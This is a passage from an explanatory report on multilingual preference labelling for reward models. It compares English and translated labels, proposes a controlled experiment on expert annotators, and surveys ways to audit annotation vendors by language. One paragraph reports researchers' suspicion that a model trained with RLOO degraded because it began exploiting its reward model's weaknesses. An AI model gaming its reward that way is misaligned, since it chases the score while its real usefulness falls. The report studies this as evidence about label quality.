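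Hong and colleagues attribute the English advantage to how training changes the model's internal representations. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how similar its representations were across languages. Training on English kept the representations closest to the original model's, while training on Korean made them the most similar across languages. They argue that the original representations already encode a good understanding of each language, so a reward model should preserve them. Translation errors are another possible cause, particularly in reasoning, where a mistranslated variable name or formula can make a correct answer wrong.

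The comparison is also only between English labels and machine translations of them, with no labels from Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese speakers. The original English labels did better. Wu and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale. Across 30 pairs of languages, improving a model with a reward model trained in another language gave an average win rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.5% when they translated the labels first. Both results are good reasons not to translate labels, but neither shows whether a Korean annotator's own judgements would have done better.

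Hong and colleagues then used reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained Qwen on those pairs with DPO. Training on the English reward model's choices raised the win rate by up to 9.3 points and worked at least as well as using the target-language reward models in every language, with a tie in Chinese. GPT-4o judged the answers, again on translated prompts.

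### Whether translated tests favour English

Several of these results come from translated tests. *CroCo* (2026) describes even the larger m-RewardBench as a set of prompts and responses translated into 23 languages. The correct answers still come from the English original.

This doesn't obviously help an English reward model against one trained on translated labels. Translated test items resemble translated training data, including its stiff phrasing, so if anything they should favor the model trained on translated labels. They put native labels at a disadvantage. Suppose a Hindi annotator's labels have taught a reward model that *tum* is the wrong pronoun for addressing a landlord. In a translated test, the pronoun depends on the translation system and is unrelated to which response the test counts as better, so what the model learned about pronouns can't raise its score and may lower it.

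Translation also makes the scores harder to interpret. ArmoRM, an existing reward model that Hong and colleagues tested, scored 90.4% in English and 69.6% in Chinese. The model may handle Chinese less well, or the translation may have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

Tests built from native text are rarer, and the evidence from 2025 is mixed. *mR3* (2025) compared reward models trained only on English data with its own multilingual ones. The English-only models scored best on the original RewardBench but did worse on three multilingual tests. One was IndoPref, an Indonesian preference dataset that people wrote from scratch. The English-only models also did worse on m-RewardBench, so English-only training doesn't always win on translated tests. But the multilingual models learned from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, so their success doesn't show how much native speakers' labels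 help.

The opposite result comes from *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025). Its method relies on the fact that a model trained with DPO contains a hidden reward model. The score of a response is

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is high when training has made the response more likely. The researchers took such a score from a model trained on English preferences and applied it to instructions in other languages. On average it was more accurate than a reward model trained on real votes from Chatbot Arena, which include votes in many languages. GPT-4o decided which response was better, on 100 pairs per language, and the two reward models differed in much more than their labels. The study also found that translating responses into English before scoring them made the scores unreliable.

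Neither study holds everything constant except who gave the labels. *CHEEMS* comes closer for Chinese, using labels from Chinese speakers and a Chinese test, but it compared human annotators with a model rather than experts with other people.

### The language a model practises in

Dang and colleagues seem to contradict Hong and colleagues by concluding that preference data in many languages is necessary. They trained Cohere's Aya 23 on four mixtures of preference data and compared each resulting model with the original. The table shows each model's win percentage minus its loss percentage on open-ended questions.

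| Training data | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | RLOO, languages not in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 2.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 4.7 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 9.9 | 16.0 | |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 11.2 | 16.4 | |

The first three mixtures are the same size, so the gains come from the mix of languages. Adding Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese helped even in the 18 languages still missing from the data. With RLOO, the margin in English also rose from 9 to 25 points, although the data contained only a fifth as many English prompts.

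These results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Hong and colleagues changed the language of the reward model's training data, but always trained their language model on answers in the target language. Wu and colleagues' models also wrote in the target language. Dang and colleagues kept the same reward model and changed the languages in which the language model was trained. The results suggest that a developer may be able to use some English judgements but should still train the language model in Hindi. For DPO on pairs whose two responses are in different languages, *CroCo* recommends writing the prompt in the language of the preferred response.

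Dang and colleagues' gains provide little evidence about human labels, because a reward model ranked the training responses. GPT-4-Turbo judged the final answers. The reward model and GPT-4-Turbo had agreed on 87.3% of rankings in an earlier check, so some of the measured improvement may reflect their shared preferences. The researchers who built the test questions avoided cultural and geographic references. Professionals had corrected the translations in only five of the languages, including Hindi.

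One result is weak evidence that better labels would help. When trained on 230,000 prompts, the RLOO model got much worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that it had begun to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, which a larger set of languages and prompts may expose. If they are right, a reward model with fewer weaknesses would have allowed longer training, and good human labels in those languages are one way to build it.

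### Training on experts' revisions

*MIDB* (2025) trained a model on about 36,800 revisions by human experts in 16 languages, an average of 2,300 per language. The experts improved instruction data (prompts with example answers for a model to imitate) rather than choosing between texts.

Each original and its revision could form a preference pair, as in *CAPO*, but the revision would be the preferred answer by definition. The experts would never have to choose between two flawed answers, as preference labellers do, so *MIDB* can't show whether expert preference labels are worth their price.

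### The missing experiment

To answer that question, an experiment has to change the annotators and nothing else. In Hindi it could work like this:

1. Native speakers write about 8,000 prompts, roughly the size of HelpSteer3-Preference's multilingual subset, and two response writers answer each one.
2. A group of expert annotators and a group of ordinary fluent speakers label every pair, with the same guidelines and the same number of labels per pair.
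3. The developer trains one reward model on each set of labels and uses each to train a copy of the same language model, with identical prompts, steps and learning rate.
4. Native speakers from neither group compare the two models' answers to new Hindi prompts, without knowing which model wrote which.

If these speakers prefer the expert-trained model's answer 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two training runs on identical labels can produce different models, so the developer should repeat the third step several times for each group. The developer should also report answer lengths, given what happened with the English reward model.

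Comparing equal numbers of labels would show whether expert labels are better, but not whether they are worth the money. Suppose experts make random errors on 10% of pairs and ordinary annotators on 20%. By the formula for close preferences, one expert label then carries as much information as $0.8^2/0.6^2 \approx 1.8$ ordinary ones. A developer who pays experts three times as much would do better to buy more ordinary labels, unless the ordinary annotators tend to make the same mistakes. A third group of models, trained on as many ordinary labels as the expert budget would buy, would test this. A fourth, trained with an English reward model, would show whether the developer needed Hindi labels at all.

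None of the studies above ran this experiment. HelpSteer3-Preference changed the languages, prompts and annotators together. *CHEEMS* used different prompts for its human and GPT-4o labels. Meta is probably closest to having the data needed, because *MENLO*'s experts and the vendor's annotators graded some of the same responses. But *MENLO* has only about 137 pairs per language variety, and its experts graded only a subset, so Meta would have to pool many languages to train even a small reward model on each set of grades.

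## How annotation pipelines are audited and what audits have found

A developer who can't afford that experiment can still check the labels. Suppose a vendor supplies 50,000 preference labels, 95% of them in Hindi and 5% in Maithili, a language of Bihar and Nepal that usually shares Hindi's script. Nobody on the developer's staff reads either language. The developer can build checks into the labeling as it happens, or audit the finished labels by having someone re-examine a sample. Developers usually rely on experts with proven skill in the language for this, though some use a model instead.

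### Entry tests, gold items and overlapping labels

Entry tests keep out people who don't know the language. They matter most on large projects, where no manager can know every worker. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, had over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. A spoken interview like *MENLO*'s is hard to fake. But entry tests can't catch an annotator who passes and then gives the work to someone else, or who later stops paying attention.

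Gold items can catch both, because annotators answer them as they work. Someone who clicks at random has only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. But a set of gold items tests only the skills its writers thought of. If two of the 20 items depend on judging politeness, an annotator with weak Hindi can guess on those two, answer the rest correctly and score at least 18. She would fail only if the developer scored politeness separately, used enough items to measure it, and had someone with better Hindi than hers write them.

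Auditors can check labels without an answer key by having several annotators label the same pair of responses. Disagreements point to careless annotators and to pairs in which neither response is clearly better. This method doesn't catch errors that all the annotators share, such as those introduced by a translation tool they all use.

### Relabelling and adjudication

In blind relabelling, a second native speaker labels a sample of finished pairs without seeing the first label. This is the most direct check on a label, but the share of pairs on which the two people differ isn't the error rate, because the auditor makes mistakes too. If the first annotator errs at rate $e$ and the auditor at rate $a$, independently, they differ on a share

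$$e(1-a) + a(1-e)$$

If the annotator's error rate is $e = 5\%$ and the auditor's is $a = 10\%$, they disagree on 14% of pairs. In 1,000 pairs, the annotator is wrong in 45 of the 140 disagreements and the auditor is wrong in the other 95. Both are wrong on another five pairs, so they agree and the audit misses these errors.

Showing auditors the first label saves time but makes their judgments less independent. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, two native speakers per language checked the same ready-made labels, and their agreement reached a kappa of at least 0.80. Some of that agreement may come from both speakers accepting the existing label by default.

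Reviewing existing annotations helps find errors that the first pass missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), annotators revised translation error marks made by themselves, another person or an automatic system. They changed their own marks least and the system's most. The second pass increased the number of marked errors in every case, including when annotators reviewed their own work. This applies mainly to preference projects that also ask annotators to mark errors, because a choice between A and B alone provides no list of errors to extend.

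Someone then has to adjudicate the disputed cases. For *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) machine-translated a test of AI customer-service agents into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. Native speakers marked a translation as having a major issue if it could change the correct action or result. Adjudicators overruled five such findings in Indonesian. In four of them, the reviewer had objected to translated values that the software deliberately converts back to English before use. A fluent reviewer couldn't have known that from the text alone, so adjudicators may need to know the task as well as the language. If the five findings had stood, Indonesian would have had seven major issues, the limit for passing.

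When guidelines are vague, experts can make labelling errors that checking doesn't catch. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) began with about 195,000 short texts in 22 languages that native or proficient experts had labelled for attributes of the speaker. Errors remained after a verification step. The guidelines were so general that the experts relied on personal judgement, and their interpretations differed between languages.

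### Monitoring annotators over time, and paying them

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many preference labels a company must inspect to notice that an annotator has become less careful. In its model, an annotator reads a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest.

The usual check compares her labels with an expert's. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first response, and the expert would choose it with probability $p_e$, the chance that the two match is

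$$\tfrac12 + 2\eta\,(p - \tfrac12)(p_e - \tfrac12)$$

On close pairs both brackets are small, so a careful annotator matches the expert hardly more often than a careless one. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose giving her some pairs twice, to see whether she repeats her choice. Even a careful annotator sometimes wavers. If she picks at random with probability $\delta$ the second time, she repeats her choice with probability

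$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

The table applies these formulas to an annotator who reads every pair and one who guesses on 20% of them. The last column shows how many pairs a company must inspect to have only a 10% chance of mistaking either annotator for the other.

| Check | Matches, careful annotator | Matches, annotator who guesses on 20% | Pairs to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, on pairs where 70% of people agree | 58.0% | 56.4% | About 6,300 |
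| Expert, on pairs where 95% of people agree | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 115 |
| Repeated pairs, careful annotator reverses 5% | 95% | 86% | About 65 |
| Repeated pairs, careful annotator reverses 20% | 80% | 74% | About 320 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, for three real preference datasets including HelpSteer, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even with perfect knowledge of how people's preferences divide. A fourth dataset, with clearer preferences, needed far fewer. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company would need to check a few hundred labels per annotator every week. They point out that the company could instead hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then need someone to check the experts' work.

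Repeated pairs cost less, but they measure care rather than skill. An annotator who sincerely thinks *tum* is the right way to address a landlord will choose it both times. Annotators who always pick the longer response, or who ask the same chatbot for an answer, will also repeat their choices. It makes sense to use repeated pairs for every annotator and save the experts for pairs with a clear answer that depends on language.

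Inspection results can also determine an annotator's pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare an all-or-nothing bonus with one that rises steadily with the annotator's match rate. For each, they measure the shortfall from the result the company could get if it observed the annotator's care directly. With $n$ inspected labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for the all-or-nothing bonus and $1/n$ for the rising one, and no other contract shrinks it faster. Going from 100 inspected labels to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its size with the all-or-nothing bonus and to 25% with the rising one.

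These are mathematical results about rates, so the better bonus for a small number of inspections could depend on the details. They also assume that an annotator can choose any level of care. Earlier work by Frick and colleagues found that the two-level bonus does best when she can choose only among a few fixed levels. Either bonus rewards whatever the company measures. If the company pays annotators for agreeing with the majority, a translator who is the only one to notice the rude pronoun will earn less even though she is right.

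### Comparing vendors and testing the language automatically

*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes how FLORES, a widely used set of 3,001 English sentences translated for testing translation systems, was checked. One company translated the sentences and another scored the translations out of 100, because a company has a reason to pass its own work. Translations that scored below 90 went back for another attempt. In the larger version described in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), 10 languages needed retranslation, down from 45. Translators and reviewers had agreed on language standards in advance, which may have improved the translations or simply reduced disputes.

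For preference labels, a developer could send the same 200 pairs to two vendors and have a third party adjudicate the differences. HelpSteer3-Preference used two vendors but assigned them different languages, so its data can't show which one had better annotators. Comparing vendors misses any error that both make.

Automatic tests can check whether every response is in the right language and script. The simplest test counts the characters that belong to the expected script. It would have caught Gnani.AI's model answering Indian-language questions in English. But it would accept a Hindi answer to a Maithili prompt and reject legitimate Hindi written in Latin letters.

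Programs that identify languages from their words can do better, but they struggle with small languages. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited web text that others had collected and tested such programs on it. One program, CLD3, averaged only 40.6% precision on sentence pairs. In the worst collections, filtering with a stronger program raised the median share of pairs in the right languages from 13.8% to 43.9%, but discarded 77.5% of the pairs worth keeping. Chatbot responses are longer and cleaner than snippets of web text, so these programs should make fewer mistakes on them.

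Consistency tests also work without someone who reads the language, but neither kind of test measures whether a message is polite. Nguyen and colleagues compared 14,890 product names in translated customer orders with the translated catalogue and found 2,849 mismatches, including 820 in Vietnamese and 140 in Filipino.

### Why an audit must sample by language

Small audits estimate error rates imprecisely. If an auditor finds eight errors in 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 4% to 15%, so a developer who accepts labels with up to 10% errors still doesn't know whether to accept these.

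Mixing languages makes this worse. Suppose the vendor's Hindi labels have a 5% error rate and its Maithili labels 30%. The pooled rate is

$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 6.25\%$$

which looks acceptable. A random sample of 200 labels contains only about ten in Maithili, of which about three will be wrong. With exactly ten, there is a 15% chance that the auditor finds at most one error.

| How the auditor draws 200 labels | Hindi | Maithili | Expected errors in Maithili | 95% interval for Maithili, given that many errors |
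|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole dataset | 190 | 10 | 3 | 11 to 60% |
| 100 from each language | 100 | 100 | 30 | 22 to 40% |

Both samples cost the same, but only the second gives a useful figure for Maithili. To get an overall rate from it, the auditor has to weight each language by its share of the data, and the standard error of that rate rises only from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points. A random sample would need about 2,000 labels to include 100 in Maithili. Likewise, 200 labels drawn at random from the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference would include about four in Indonesian.

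Kreutzer and colleagues audited mC4, a web collection covering 101 languages. They found that 92.7% of the audited text was correct when languages were weighted by their number of sentences, but 72.4% when each language counted equally. The first figure is higher because a randomly drawn sentence has a 63% chance of coming from one of the eight largest languages, where nearly all the text is good.

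*DialogPII* (2026), a dataset of artificial conversations in 11 languages, shows a similar pattern. A program transferred labels marking personal information from the original conversations to transcripts and flagged 7.23% of the labels for human review. The rate was between 4 and 7% in most languages, but about 15% in Hindi and 14% in Arabic. A flag meant that the correct position of a label was uncertain, so these aren't error rates. A team that used the overall rate to plan its Hindi review would have planned for about half the work.

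*SEATauBench* set a separate limit for each language. Its rule fails a language with at least 95% probability if 5% or more of its translations have major issues:

| Language | Translations reviewed | Minor issues | Major issues | Most major issues allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 254 | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Thai | 200 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Filipino | 183 | 42 | 0 | 4 |
| Vietnamese | 167 | 24 | 1 | 3 |
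| Mandarin | 200 | 38 | 1 | 5 |

All five passed. The guarantee assumes random sampling, but the team added some translations to the review for coverage, so the true protection may differ a little from 95%. The limit also covers only major issues. Reviewers found minor ones, which affect wording but not meaning or use, in 23% of the Filipino translations. Minor issues hardly matter when testing whether an agent books the right flight, but in preference data they may decide which response is better, so an auditor would have to count them.

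### What audits of released text have found

The best-known audits of multilingual data examined text or translations, not preference labels, so they don't measure how often preference labels are wrong. They show that the data for a small language can be very poor even when the dataset looks fine overall.

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages. The volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets.

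| Dataset | Collections audited | Correct lines, average collection | Collections under half correct | Collections with no correct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 44 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 4 | 0 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 9 | 0 |

Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that such problems went unnoticed because developers had tested the datasets mainly on larger languages. They deliberately favoured the smallest collections in their audit, so the audit's averages don't describe the datasets as a whole.

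Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the same method to Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. One collection reportedly contains more than 8.7 million Lombard-English sentence pairs. Of the 100 pairs they checked, 99 were unusable, which puts the usable share of the whole collection below about 6%. In datasets compiled by hand, 72% to 100% of the pairs were usable.

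An audit of FLORES+, the current version of FLORES, found no faulty Lombard translations. But only 11 to 17% of the text used spellings from the Eastern varieties of Lombard, and some sentences mixed spelling systems. The auditor spoke an Eastern variety, which probably made the gap easier to notice. Similarly, Hindi labels that reflect only Delhi speech could pass every test for errors.

Two other teams checked FLORES translations in more detail. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had one native speaker per language assess the first 50 sentences. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had volunteers review both public parts of the dataset, which contain about 1,000 sentences each.

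| Language | Audit | Sentences | Share with at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | Taguchi and colleagues | 50 | 98% |
| South Azerbaijani | Taguchi and colleagues | 50 | 76% |
| Asante Twi | Taguchi and colleagues | 50 | 46% |
| Japanese | Taguchi and colleagues | 50 | 32% |
| Hausa | Abdulmumin and colleagues | 997 and 1,012 | 63.4% and 6.9% |
| Zulu | Abdulmumin and colleagues | 997 and 1,012 | 19.1% and 22.3% |
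| Xitsonga | Abdulmumin and colleagues | 1,012 | 8.2% |
| Northern Sotho | Abdulmumin and colleagues | 997 and 1,012 | 6.7% and 6.1% |

The contrast with Lombard arises partly because the audits applied different standards. Signoroni and Rychlý asked whether a translation was usable, while Taguchi and colleagues counted every spelling mistake. In South Azerbaijani, 29 of the 50 sentences had spelling faults, many of them involving an invisible character that separates letters. Writers differ on whether to use it, but the auditor strongly preferred it. Spelling conventions can't explain the Jinghpaw result, where 13 of the 50 translations had errors serious enough to make them unusable.

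All four languages also scored below the original threshold of 90, from 40 for Jinghpaw to 76 for Japanese. But FLORES-101 never defined its score in detail, so Taguchi and colleagues had to devise a formula. A claim of 90% quality means little unless the formula is given, since Twi rose from 70 to 94, and passed, under a second formula that counts errors per word.

The Japanese audit found that the translators had used the polite register throughout, although most of the sentences came from written sources such as news articles, where Japanese normally uses a neutral register. The auditor didn't mark any individual sentence as having the wrong register, so a count of faults alone would have missed the problem.

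Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that a machine produced a significant part of the supposedly human Hausa translation. For example, it rendered the organisation Planned Parenthood as "planned parents". Few sentences matched Google Translate's output exactly, but several wrong word choices did. Google Translate may have changed since, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. If they are right, someone sold machine output as professional work, and it passed a separate company's review of a 20% sample.

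The large difference between the two parts of the Hausa set suggests that auditors should sample every batch as well as every language. But the reviewers may have been stricter with the first part. The sentences they corrected in the second part changed about twice as much as those in the first, perhaps because the reviewers fixed only the worst ones.

### Audits of preference data

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited preference data for the human values it expresses. Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by value, after agreeing closely on a trial set of 200 (alpha of 0.85). Seeking information accounted for 37% of the examples, and justice and human or animal rights for 3%. The researchers also found unethical responses that annotators had marked as the better choice. A model trained on the researchers' labels then classified all of HH-RLHF and two other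 datasets, and matched human judgement on 84% of 500 checked examples. HH-RLHF is in English, and the audit didn't estimate how many of its preference labels are wrong.

Comparable audits that relabel preference data in other languages are hard to find, but HelpSteer3-Preference is public and would allow one. Relabeling 100 pairs from each of its 13 languages, with two new annotators per pair, would require 2,600 labels. At five minutes per label, this would take about 217 hours, plus adjudication. Auditors could relabel all of the roughly 170 Indonesian pairs. An audit of this dataset would probably find fewer errors than the original annotators made, because the filter had already removed the pairs with the most disagreement.

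### Who can audit a language the buyer can't read

A developer's own staff can do some auditing in languages they don't know. Kreutzer and colleagues had people who didn't know a language repeat some of the audits using dictionaries and web searches. On CCAligned, their verdicts on whether a line was correct matched those of proficient speakers 79% of the time. Agreement was 96% in Bambara, a language of Mali, and 64% in Turkish. The Bambara lines may have been easier to judge because so many were obviously bad.

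This works for spotting gibberish and text in the wrong language, but the audit had no category for text that is correct but unnatural. Someone who can't read Hindi can't tell which of two fluent Hindi messages to a landlord is better, so she can't audit a preference label for them.

The developer therefore needs a native speaker who doesn't work for the vendor. Universities and language communities can be good places to look. The volunteers who corrected FLORES were students and researchers in computing and linguistics working on their own languages. Such people can be hard to find even for widely spoken languages. *SEATauBench* left out Malay and Lao for lack of native reviewers, although tens of millions of people speak Malay.

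A developer without reviewers may use a language model instead. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, compared models with professional translators and linguists, who had marked errors in machine-translated test questions in nine European languages. The best model, GPT-5.2, found 44% of the passages the professionals had marked. Its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. Each language had only 25 questions and one annotator, so part of that range is due to chance. *MQM Re-Annotation* found a similar gap in two language pairs, where people initially marked 2.7 times as many errors as automatic systems did.

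Developers train models on plenty of text in all nine of those languages. Maithili has far less text, and fewer professional translators who could measure how many errors the model misses. An LLM check is therefore likely to be weakest in the languages where experts are scarcest, and a developer without experts won't know how weak it is. In the survey by Doğruöz, Adelani and colleagues, some researchers used a model as the judge in such languages without checking it.

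A model may be more useful for deciding what people should check first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used models this way to find mistakes in datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas. The method relies on models rarely flagging a correct formula as wrong, and the paper advises testing that assumption on a small set for every new dataset or model. For Maithili, a Maithili speaker would need to check that set. She should also read a random sample of the labels that the model didn't flag, since a model that finds under half of the errors will leave many unflagged.

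### Annotators who use chatbots

HelpSteer3-Preference allowed annotators to search the internet but banned LLM tools. Such bans are hard to enforce. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 had seen responses they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. In nine cases, workers had admitted using an AI tool. After detecting such responses, 38.6% of the affected researchers rejected the work, and the same share blocked the workers. The signs they relied on can be wrong, so acting on them may penalise honest people.

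The style of a written answer might reveal that an annotator used a chatbot, but a preference label is a single click and has no style to examine. HelpSteer3-Preference also required annotators to justify each preference briefly in English. However, an honest annotator in Hanoi might use a chatbot only to correct her English, so a justification that reads like chatbot output doesn't prove that a chatbot chose the preferred response.

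*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the workers' choices. The organiser has a model label the same items, then checks whether two workers agree with each other more than the similarity of their labels to the model's would explain.

Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of pairs, and two honest annotators are each right 90% of the time. On the pairs where the model picks A, the two agree 82% of the time, compared with 62% expected by chance, for a kappa of about 0.53. If both annotators copy the model, they always pick A on these pairs, so their agreement is perfect but no higher than expected by chance. If the model is wrong on 40% of pairs, the honest annotators' kappa rises to 0.63, so copying should be easier to detect in languages where the model is weak.

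Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that their method reliably detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets. It would probably miss two annotators who copy the same chatbot if the organiser tests for a different one. Their answers would differ from the tested chatbot's on the same items, as the answers of two honest annotators do.

### What developers disclose and what outsiders can verify

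Wang and colleagues disclose more than most about HelpSteer3-Preference. They name both vendors and publish the guidelines, the annotators' countries and the data.

| Claim about HelpSteer3-Preference | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The mix of languages | Yes, by counting the samples |
| Annotators penalised responses in the wrong language | Yes, for a speaker of the prompt's language |
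| The labels name the better response | Yes, by relabelling a sample |
| Annotators agreed before filtering | No, the published kappas describe filtered labels |
| Annotators were fluent | Not directly, only the vendor tested them |
| Annotators did not use LLM tools | Not with any certainty |

Outsiders can check far less about commercial models. Meta published the multilingual share of its Llama 3 comparisons, but not how often its annotators agreed in each language. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists to label data, directly or through vendors. Nobody outside those companies can measure how good that work is in Hindi or Thai without the labels.

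A developer that buys labels can ask for more information than an outsider gets. The contract could require the vendor to report, for each language, the number of annotators, their agreement before filtering, their gold-item scores by type of error and the share of labels removed. It could also let the developer send 100 pairs per language to a native speaker of its choice and make payment for each language depend on the result.
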